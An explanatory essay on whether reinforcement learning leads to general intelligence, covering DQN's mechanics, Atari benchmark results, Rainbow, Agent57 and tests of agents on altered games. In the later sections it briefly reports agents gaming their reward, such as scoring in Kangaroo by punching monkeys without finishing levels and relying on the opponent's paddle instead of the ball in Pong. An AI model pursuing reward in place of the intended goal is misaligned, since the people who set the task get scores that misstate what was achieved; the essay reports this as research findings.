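# Is reinforcement learning a path to general intelligence, and is the hard part the learning rule or the observations and actions?

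## What does the argument claim, and which parts of an agent does it compare?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Researchers were applying it to backgammon in the 1990s. In the 2010s DeepMind, a London company, built DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. Some researchers saw it as a first sign of general intelligence. Three claims grew out of that work: that such programs already have the ingredients of general intelligence, that maximising reward is enough to produce it, and that the learning procedure is a small part of the problem while perception and action are the hard part.

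The claims matter more now than they did then, because AI companies use reinforcement learning as a main way to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* reports that over 2024 the companies moved a growing share of their training budgets to the stage after a model has learned to predict text, where much of the work is reinforcement learning. Some of the field's pioneers are now pursuing reinforcement learning without human data. David Silver's company hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Richard Sutton's Oak Lab wants agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start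 It Again*.

### The agent and its environment

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots attackers, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that lets a program play this game and hundreds of others through the same interface. At each step the program receives an observation, by default a single screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses an action, one of 18 combinations of joystick position and button. It then receives a reward, usually the change in the score, and the next screen. In the paper's experiments, the program chose an action twelve times per second of play. An episode (one play of the game) ended when the game was over or after five minutes, so it could include up to about 3,600 decisions.

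The decision-maker in this loop is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. That includes a robot's motors and cameras, and a person's muscles and eyes. The reward is also part of the environment, even if an organ inside the body computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it would have no task left.

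An agent's observation space is the set of inputs it can receive at each step, and its action space is the set of outputs it can choose from. Together with their timing, these make up the agent's interface. Designers have a good deal of freedom in choosing it. In the textbook chapter's example, a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. All four describe the same journey, but they give a learner very different problems.

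What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and twelve decisions a second, 20 points ten seconds away are worth about 6 now. The agent's policy is its mapping from what it has observed to what it does. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A submarine deep under water with little air left may be scoring well, but its situation has low value. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the agent's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) in response to experience. DQN's rule, for instance, adjusts estimates of how much return each action will bring.

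An observation may not contain everything that matters. A single frame of Seaquest shows where a torpedo is but not which way it is moving. The textbook uses "state" only for a description that includes everything about the past that affects the future, and an agent that receives only screens has to build that description from memory.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers have a standard mathematical model of the environment but not of the agent. A particular algorithm such as Q-learning might control an agent, but it does not define what an agent is. Because there is no agreed list of an agent's parts, it is safer to ask what makes a given task hard than which part of the agent is the hard one.

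### General intelligence, general algorithms and general agents

General intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, including settings the agent has not met before. The wording comes close to that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike and so could not depend on any particular senses, hardware or goals. They arrived at theirs after surveying some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They also turned it into a formula:

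Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is capped. V is the expected return of policy π in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments get the most weight. K can't be computed in general, so the measure is theoretical and can't be applied directly to a real agent.

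In their definition, Legg and Hutter guide the agent with rewards, much as experimenters feed rats, because there is no way to explain the task to it. They concede that a low score may mean the agent could not solve the problem or only that it never found out what the problem was. Their formula also has no separate term for the interface. Seaquest played from pixels and Seaquest played from the console's memory count as two environments in the sum, so the measure would show that an agent did badly on one of them but not why.

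A general algorithm can learn many tasks when trained on each one separately, while a general agent, once trained, can handle many tasks, including new ones. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning methods on five games and then ran them on fifty others, which is a fair test of whether an algorithm generalizes. (One method that tried to pick out objects on the screen did reasonably well on the first five games and far worse on the rest.) But each game had its own learner, trained from scratch for 5,000 episodes, so nothing learned in Seaquest carried over to Boxing. DeepMind's Gato is closer to a general agent. According to the company's description, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*, "the same network with the same weights" plays Atari, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. This shows breadth, but it doesn't show whether such a system can handle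 tasks outside its training, which the definition of general intelligence requires.

### Five things that can make a task hard

Suppose an agent has to book a train ticket. It could do so through at least three interfaces.

| Interface | What the agent receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | A structured list of trains, times and fares | Call a named operation, such as "book", with the train and passenger filled in |
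| Text of the web page | The page's code, or a shorter list of its buttons and fields | Pick an element from the text, click it or type into it |
| Pixels | A picture of the screen | Move the pointer, click, press keys |

The booking may take two calls with an API, or forty clicks and keystrokes if the agent works from pixels. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs, whereas an agent that works from browser pixels with a mouse and keyboard, like the one OpenAI built, can try any site a person can use.

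Prior knowledge is what the agent knows or assumes before it starts learning from reward. A person using a booking page already knows that "return" means coming back and that a greyed-out button does nothing. A program without that knowledge has to discover all of it by clicking. In the essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao concludes from the failure of early reinforcement learning on web tasks that such priors may matter more than the algorithm or the environment. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, David Silver holds nearly the opposite view, that language models are limited because they rely on human knowledge.

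The environment and its reward also create difficulties. Seats sell out, sessions expire, and a careless click can buy a nonrefundable ticket. If the agent is rewarded only for buying the right ticket, and it starts by clicking at random, it will almost never receive a reward. Engineers can reduce these problems by providing a practice copy of the site or rewarding each completed field, though the textbook warns that an agent rewarded for such subgoals may achieve them without ever reaching the goal.

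Once the agent has made some attempts, the learning rule is used to estimate which of the forty actions led to the confirmation page. A better rule extracts more from each attempt. The API also makes this easier, because the whole booking takes two calls instead of forty actions.

The last part is computation, which covers how many attempts the agent can make, how large it is, and how long it can work on each decision. Bellemare and colleagues also ran a search program that spent around 15 seconds before each move trying out possible futures. In Seaquest it scored 5,132, against 665 for the best learning agent and 156 for a human beginner. The search could also save and restore the game, which gave it a perfect model that the learners lacked, so the gap is not all due to computation.

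In almost every comparison, changing one of the five parts tends to change another. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that browsed shop pages as code with agents that used APIs or a search index. The browsing agents scored 9 points lower on average on F1, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. On search tasks, the index and one of the two APIs also needed only a half to a fifth as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that agents working through web pages used 1.5 to 20.8 times as many tokens per task as agents typing commands, in every category of task but one. The effect of a poor interface can therefore appear partly as more computation. It also depends on which model uses the interface. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), the stronger models did better with a page's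 full code than with a short list of its elements, while weaker models often did worse.

### The three claims

With the five sources of difficulty apart, the claims can stand as separate sentences.

1. Agents that learn video games from pixels and score already have the ingredients of general intelligence.
2. Maximising reward in a rich enough environment is enough to produce general intelligence.
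3. The interface, meaning perception and action, is harder to get right than the learning rule.

The claim about ingredients would gain support if the components of a game-playing agent could master new kinds of task when engineers only enlarged them or gave them more varied experience. Skill that disappears after a trivial change counts against the claim. Delfosse and Blüml (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report game agents that fail to cross a road with no cars on it, or to catch the ball in Pong when the opposing paddle is easier to beat. These failures count against the trained agents, but less clearly against the algorithm, which might do better with more varied games to train on. The claim is also hard to test unless someone lists the ingredients beforehand, because a defender can otherwise respond to every failure by saying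 that the ingredients are there and only the quantity is wrong.

The best evidence that reward is enough would be an agent that started without human data and acquired perception, language and social skill from reward alone. An ability that reward cannot produce, or a goal that no reward can express, would count against the claim. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain knowledge, learning, perception and several other abilities. The answer depends largely on whether "enough" means enough in principle or enough within a feasible amount of experience. Today's language models provide little evidence either way, because they learn first from human text and only later from reward.

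The comparison between interface and learning rule is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher can vary the observations and actions while holding the rule fixed, then do the reverse, and see which makes the larger difference. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) report in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* that most robotics practitioners leave the algorithm alone and tune everything around it. That includes rewards and starting positions, so only part of their evidence concerns the interface. The textbook gives the claim some indirect support. It calls the choice of states and actions "more art than science" and mainly covers what happens once someone has made that choice.

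Recent work on computer use offers evidence on both sides. Yu Su's essay *Computer Use* (2025) sees a modern Moravec's paradox (the observation that what is effortless for people is often hard for machines) in systems that win mathematics medals but struggle with a mouse. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same models the same tasks through a graphical interface and through an API. The scores were within four points of each other, and the graphical interface did better in two of the four competitions. This is evidence against the idea that perception and action are still the main obstacle for such models. It does not show that they never were, because these models already had a great deal of prior knowledge, including knowledge of what screens look like. If acquiring that knowledge was the hard part, the claim about the interface could be wrong even if the learning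 rule is small.

Someone can accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two. A person who thinks reward is enough may find Atari too simple an environment to have produced the ingredients, and may expect the next advance to come from a better learning rule. A roboticist who has spent months adjusting sensors and controls may be sure that the interface is the hard part, yet doubt that reward alone will ever teach a machine to talk. Someone who thinks DQN has the right components may also think that they need human text to start from and that pixels were never much of an obstacle.

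## How does a DQN agent learn a video game from pixels and score?

A deep Q-network (DQN) agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated return. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained one on seven Atari games. Their larger version, published in *Nature* in 2015, covered 49 games.

Q-learning, the learning rule in DQN, was about twenty years old by then. In the 1990s, TD-Gammon had already used a neural network that learned from reward to play backgammon at a superhuman level. But similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers went less well, and researchers showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates get further and further from the true values. Most of the field turned to linear methods, which multiply hand-designed features by learned weights and add up the results. DQN contributed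 a way to train a deep network with Q-learning that stayed stable in practice, though without a proof of stability.

### From the screen to a choice

An Atari console draws 60 screens a second. Before DQN receives them, a program converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four recent ones into a single input. DQN chooses an action on every fourth screen, or 15 times a second, and the console repeats that action until the next choice.

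The input goes into a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that slides small filters across an image to detect the same shape anywhere on the screen. *Rainbow*, a later DeepMind paper (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), describes the standard version as three layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units that combines information from the whole image. The network has to develop filters for things like a ball or a submarine without a programmer specifying what they look like, and it does so because these filters help to predict the score.

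The network outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Mnih and colleagues found that in Seaquest, the highest Q-value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and dropped back once the enemy was gone.

At first the Q-values are meaningless, and an agent that always followed them would never find out what the other actions do. DQN therefore picks a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated one otherwise, a method called epsilon-greedy. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 (pure chance) to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.

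### One update

After each choice the agent has a record of what happened: the screens before, the action, the reward and the screens after. If its estimates were perfect, the Q-value of the action would equal the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. DQN measures how far they are from agreeing and uses the squared difference as its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

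L(θ) = (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The network's parameters are θ, and θ⁻ is an older copy of them.

Suppose the agent hits a brick in Breakout and receives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, the best Q-value in the next situation is 10, and the network's estimate for the action it took was 9.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the estimate was 1.4 too low and the loss is 1.96. The update adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the estimate towards 10.9. If that action had ended the game, there would be no next situation, so the target would be 1 and the estimate 8.5 too high.

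The correction is small, and the target is itself partly an estimate. But the reward of 1 is observed, and over many updates it raises the value of the situation before the hit, then the situation before that one, until moving the paddle to the right place has a high Q-value long before the ball arrives. Because all situations share the same parameters, an update for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens. This lets the agent cope with screens it has never seen, but it can also spread errors.

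Two additions keep the errors in check. The first is a replay memory, which stores the last million transitions, or about 18 hours of play. Every four decisions, DQN draws 32 transitions at random and learns from those, so it uses each one about eight times on average. Random draws matter because consecutive screens are nearly identical. They also prevent a feedback loop in which an agent that prefers moving left collects data only about the left side of the screen and learns from nothing else. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's own account of the work, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

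The other addition is the target network, the older copy θ⁻ in the formula. DQN computes its targets from this copy, which stays fixed between occasional updates. If the current network supplied its own targets, raising the estimate of 9.5 would probably also raise the 10 for the very similar next screen, and the target would keep moving away.

### What DQN achieved

In 2013 each agent trained on 10 million frames, roughly two days of play. The table compares the agents' average scores with those of random play, the better of two linear learners, and an expert human player who had spent about two hours on each game.

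| Game | Random | Best linear learner | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The linear learners used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Their designers had helped them considerably, for example by subtracting the background from the picture and treating each colour separately. Since the updates were so similar, most of DQN's advantage probably came from its learned representation and the replay memory that made this learning possible. The amount of training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Researchers later designed simple features that let a linear learner match DQN in several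 games.

The 2015 version used one network design and one set of settings for all 49 games, though it learned each game from scratch. It did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of them. In more than half, it got above 75% of a professional tester's score, which was the paper's threshold for human-level play. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind.

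These percentages are normalized scores, which set random play at 0% and the human at 100%:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Comparisons with human players depend heavily on who the human is. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the human reference scores that many researchers use, including 30.5 for Breakout and 42,055 for Seaquest. The 2013 agent scores about 577% in Breakout and 4% in Seaquest against those references. The mean, 290%, is far from the result in either game. The same agent's Seaquest score would be about eleven times that of the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited.

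The 2015 agents also had much more practice than the human players, who had two hours. The agents trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 38 days of continuous play according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

Even after 38 days of play, DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. Epsilon-greedy exploration is very unlikely to find that first reward. If a reward required just ten particular choices in a row out of 18 possible actions, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion tries. Until the agent finds a reward, every target in the formula combines a reward of zero with the network's own guess about future rewards, so the update has no score information to pass back to earlier actions. The failure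 is therefore weak evidence about how good the update is. The same problem affects Private Eye, Pitfall and Venture, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first points.

### What the designers supplied

Kumaran and Hassabis describe DQN as provided "only with the raw screen pixels, set of available actions and game score". This is fair in that the designers wrote no code for recognizing balls or enemies, but they did simplify the games before the agent played them.

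| What the designers did | What this removes from the problem |
|---|---|
| Turned the screens grey and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels (in 2013 they also cropped them to the playing area) | Colour and about four-fifths of the pixels |
| Merged pairs of successive screens (2015) | Flicker, since some games draw an object only on every other screen |
| Stacked four screens | The need to remember where things were a moment ago |
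| Repeated each action for four screens | Three-quarters of the decisions, which also puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward |
| Clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1 | Differences in scale between games, and between small and large rewards within a game |
| Supplied a list of valid joystick actions, between 4 and 18 in the 2013 games | The need to discover which controls exist |
| Ended a training episode whenever the player lost a life (2015) | The need to work out that losing a life is costly |

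Most of these steps change the interface, and the same few lines of code work for the whole library of games. The 2013 experiments needed only one exception. At four screens per decision, the blinking lasers in Space Invaders became invisible, so the designers used three for that game. But each step depends on something a person knew about Atari games, such as that a few successive screens are enough to show which way a ball is moving. An agent that had to choose its own frame rate and decide what to remember would face a harder problem with the same learning rule.

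Reward clipping and the extra episode endings alter the task itself. An agent with clipped rewards can't distinguish a 10-point target from a 1,000-point one, a limitation that Mnih and colleagues acknowledge. Machado and colleagues cite evidence that ending the episode with each lost life can hurt performance, and they recommend ending episodes only when the game ends.

The console also makes the task easier, because an Atari game starts in the same state every time and the same sequence of joystick movements nearly always leads to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorizing movements without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues built such a program, the Brute, which scored 6,909 in Asterix, about twice DQN's 3,501. They then introduced "sticky actions," which gave the console a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new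 one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's held steady. So DQN had learned to respond to the screen, at least well enough to recover from small disturbances.

### More from the same 200 million frames

Other researchers soon found improvements to DQN, and Hessel and colleagues combined six of them in an agent named Rainbow. Its median normalized score over 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. Rainbow matched DQN's final level after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor.

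They then removed the six improvements one at a time and found that prioritized replay and multi-step learning mattered most. Prioritized replay draws the transitions with the largest errors more often, since the agent has most to learn from those. Multi-step learning counts several real rewards before using an estimate for the rest. If the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the best Q-value after them is 10, and the discount factor is 0.99, the three-step target is 1 + 0 + 0.98 + 9.70 = 11.68. Each update then carries information about a reward back three decisions instead of one. The next most important improvement was learning the whole distribution of possible returns rather than just the average. A better exploration method helped overall but hurt in some games, and a change to the network's structure made no significant difference to the median.

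Rainbow kept DQN's simplified screens, reward clipping and single processor, so most of its gain over DQN came from the learning rule, in the broad sense that includes choosing which memories to learn from. This is the clearest case among the Atari results of a better rule producing much better play.

But changing the agent's training conditions affected its scores about as much as improving the algorithm did. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, the full set of joystick actions and no signal for lost lives. It measured the results against human world records instead of a tester with two hours of practice. On that scale, Rainbow's published median was 4.2%, and it fell to 2.6% under the stricter conditions. That 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same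 conditions.

### Planning, curiosity and 41 years of skiing

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learns a model of the game and uses it to try out sequences of moves before it acts. It had the highest median score, 2,382%, in the comparison in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but stayed below the human level in 6 of the 57 games, including Venture, where it did no better than random play. Planning helps an agent do much more with rewards it has already found, though it takes much more computation per move. It doesn't help much if the agent has never found a reward, because the model then has no reward to plan towards.

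Agent57, the subject of that paper, was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. It adds an artificial reward for novelty to the reward from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high for screens unlike those earlier in the same episode, and higher still if the agent has rarely seen similar screens in all its training. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own β (how much novelty counts) and discount factor. Before every episode, a simple procedure picks one policy, favouring those that have recently earned the most points but still trying the others.

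Rewarding an agent for novelty can conflict with rewarding it for score. In a test room where touching a coin earned a point and ended the episode, the best way to see new places was to avoid the coin. An earlier agent, which estimated both rewards with one network, collected the coin less often as the novelty reward grew. Agent57 uses a separate network for each reward. In the game Surround, where the player can either trap the opponent or keep wandering, this change raised the score from the level of random play to nearly perfect.

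Skiing was difficult because the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but receives the penalty only at the bottom of the hill. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 decisions away, or seven seconds, count for little. A factor of 0.9999 extends this horizon to about 10,000 decisions, or eleven minutes. An older agent with that setting also beat the human at Skiing, but the setting made it unstable in other games. Agent57 avoids this trade-off because its selection procedure chooses a horizon for each game.

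The gain in the last few games came mainly from better exploration and a flexible horizon, and both needed a great deal of play. Agent57 passed the human level in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. The paper's abstract attributes the result to better algorithms, while its conclusion says the method "leverages a great amount of computation". Both accounts are accurate, because the older agents would not have solved these games just by playing longer in the same way, and Agent57 still needed long training to solve them.

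Later work reduced the amount of training needed, though not equally in every game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent named MEME, which scored about 862,000 in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 763,000 after 90 billion. In Alien, MEME scored 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 253,000 after 90 billion.

### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent roughly as much practice as the human had. The agent can make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or 400,000 frames per game, which is just under two hours of play. DQN had 500 times as much practice.

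EfficientZero adapts MuZero's approach to this budget. Before every action, its second version runs a tree search over possible sequences of future moves. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) says this version has the best results on the benchmark. The agent makes up for scarce experience with computation, which works only because its learned model is accurate enough to search.

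BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a descendant of DQN that uses no model or search. It periodically resets its network and gradually changes its learning settings during training. A network that trains repeatedly on a small amount of play can become stuck on its earliest experience, and a reset lets it learn again with more recorded play available. BBF's gain comes from the learning rule combined with more computation per frame. It still scores far below human level in some games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), BBF averages 1,092 points in Alien, where the human reference is 7,128, for a normalized score of 13%. Combining BBF with an ensemble of several networks raises that score to 15%, and raises the score in Amidar from 12% to 16%.

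Agents that train on the output of their own learned model have also improved. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, compared with 125% and 49% for DreamerV3, an agent of the same type. The comparison doesn't include EfficientZero's second version, so it doesn't show whether DyMoDreamer is stronger. The mean is again lifted by a few very high scores, while in half of the games the agent gets no more than about 71% of the human score.

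The newest methods don't win in every game either. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares an algorithm of the same name with an enhanced version of Rainbow. The new agent scores 75 in Boxing to Rainbow's 28, but in Battle Zone it scores 4,880, while Rainbow scores 12,422 and DreamerV3 scores 20,300.

Most of the room for progress on Atari is now in learning from less experience. With unlimited play, agents overtook the professional tester in every game in 2020. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists some agents with mean normalized scores above 10,000%, but finds that they are still well behind human world records. With two hours of play, the best agents beat the tester on average but remain weak in some games.

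The agents have changed more than the choices designers make for them. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) adopts sticky actions and ignores lost lives, but keeps the small grey screens, the four-frame stack and the clipped rewards. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same three simplifications for its Atari tests, without sticky actions. Some help is still specific to one game. In Freeway, a chicken must cross an entire road to score, and a new agent moving at random will almost never do that within two hours. DyMoDreamer therefore makes the agent's choices far less random in that game alone, so the exploration problem is solved by hand.

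## Are game-playing agents generally intelligent in any sense?

The answer depends on whether we mean the algorithm or the agents it produces. DQN's success on 49 games with the same settings is good evidence that the algorithm is general, but each run produced an agent for a single game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) points out that both the visual system and the policy of such an agent are highly specialized for its game. Early attempts to transfer learning between networks brought only modest benefits.

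### What DQN's supporters could claim

Older game programs depended on people who knew the game. The designers of a chess program gave it rules for judging positions, and those rules were useless for anything else. DQN's designers also gave it some help, but that help suited Atari games in general, and DQN learned strategies such as tunnelling through the bricks in Breakout without anyone programming them.

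Bellemare and colleagues modestly subtitled their benchmark paper "An Evaluation Platform for General Agents", which describes the software's purpose and doesn't credit any agent with generality. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, and his colleague Dharshan Kumaran stressed how little DQN had to start from. The 2015 *Nature* paper was more ambitious. In a passage that Delfosse and Blüml quote, it describes the agent's task as forming representations of what it senses and using them "to generalize past experience to new situations". DQN did this within a game, but its designers did not test it on altered versions of a game.

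The Guardian's headline went further than any of these, reporting that the agent had been "hailed as first step towards true AI". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel quoted that headline in *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI* and disagreed with it. DeepMind researchers Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) later wrote in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that such agents can often play only the games they trained on, and that a change of goal can cause "catastrophic failure".

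### What happens when a game gets easier

HackAtari is a set of altered Atari games for testing trained agents. Its first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025 there were more than 224 on more than 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers change values in the console's memory while a game is running. In one version of Pong, a program keeps the opponent still while the ball is moving towards the agent by repeatedly resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position.

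Earlier researchers had shown that DQN does badly when a game becomes more complex. That proves little about how the agent plays, because people might also do worse. Delfosse and Blüml therefore looked for changes that don't lower human scores.

| Game | What changes |
|---|---|
| Freeway | The cars stand still, so the chicken can walk straight across |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys attack and no coconuts fall |
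| Frostbite | The ice floes line up and stop moving |
| Pong | The opponent stands still after returning the ball |
| Space Invaders | The protective shields sit one or three pixels further to the right |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The maze has a different layout |
| River Raid | The plane can shoot only at obstacles it can't avoid |

The agents included DQN and two of its descendants (C51 and i-DQN), two agents that adjust a policy directly (PPO and IMPALA), and several that work with objects on the screen instead of the whole picture. They trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions. They then played 17 games and about 30 variations (the paper gives both 30 and 32), for 30 episodes each. Each score is the agent's result minus the score of random play in the same version, and the average covers only the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme games could not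 skew it.

Every agent did significantly worse on the variations. SCoBots, which base their decisions on objects and relations such as the distance between two objects, lost the least, 20% overall. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other deep agents, still scored above the human expert on average in the changed games. Delfosse and Blüml conclude that an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than its algorithm does. This somewhat supports the view that the learning rule is the smaller part of the problem, although people had to choose the objects and relations that SCoBots could use.

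For the human comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The researchers avoided professional gamers because they might do well at any video game, which would make their scores weak evidence of adaptation. People kept up their scores in many of the variations and adapted far better than the agents did.

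This comparison isn't quite even, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents played with whatever they had learned from the original. People also tried only 15 variations, so at least half of those used on the agents have no human score to confirm that the change made the game no harder. The missing scores matter for a new maze, though hardly for stationary cars. The title's claim about intelligence is also narrower than it sounds, because the paper defines intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to such simplifications. Delfosse and Blüml presented the work at two workshops in 2025, and their project page lists it as a preprint.

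### Watching the wrong paddle

The Pong results show that an agent can play a game very well and still fail at an easier version. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the cause by turning the policies of SCoBots into readable decision trees. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

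To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play, and different DQN agents showed similar drops. The problem had not shown up in a more common check, which maps the parts of the screen that influence an agent's decisions. Those maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

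Because the opponent's paddle followed the ball during training, the agent could earn about as many points by watching the paddle as by watching the ball, so the score didn't train it to rely on the ball. To learn to rely on the ball, an agent needs games in which the paddle doesn't follow it, or some prior knowledge of what matters in a ball game. Delfosse and colleagues supplied that knowledge by removing the opponent from the list of objects SCoBots could use. This changed the observations but not the learning rule, and the retrained agents could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent.

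An agent can also score well without pursuing the game's intended goal. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The deep agents scored well without completing a level.

### How quickly people learn Frostbite

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player has to avoid birds and bears and get into the finished igloo before time runs out. The game is useful for comparing people with DQN because a good player has to plan several jumps ahead.

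The 2015 DQN agent played for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score. Lake and colleagues also looked at two improved versions, which reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. After two hours of play, the same amount the tester had, the first version, which added prioritized replay, was below 3.5%, while random play gets about 1.5%. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

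Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching an expert play on YouTube for two minutes. One scored 7,810 after 15 minutes, and the other scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional tester had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test with two players who knew what they were trying to show, but a larger experiment had similar results.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited paid online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They chose two games in which people beat the improved DQN and two in which it beats them. Each person played a game they hadn't tried before and was told only which keys to use. In all four games, people did better than random play within a minute. Within a few minutes they passed the score the agent had reached after 115 hours. In three of the games, some people reached the professional's level in 15 minutes.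 The learning curves somewhat overstate human performance, because they show each person's best score so far and leave out later, worse games.

Tsividis and colleagues then tried to find out why people learned Frostbite so quickly. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see the objects but not identify them. This made no significant difference to scores in the first game, which averaged 417 points with blurring and 356 without. Knowing about real birds doesn't help much in a game where birds can push a person along the ice. Reading the instruction manual first raised the average to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. People normally needed about five minutes of practice to get that far. The manual contained no moves to copy, and the researchers think it helped because players used it to build a model of how the game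 works.

DQN can't use a manual. It can learn only from its own actions and the score, which is a large part of why it needs so much play. In Frostbite, it helps that DQN gets points for every white floe it lands on. Without those points, it would have to build an entire igloo by accident before it received the reward for finishing a level, while a person can see what the igloo is for.

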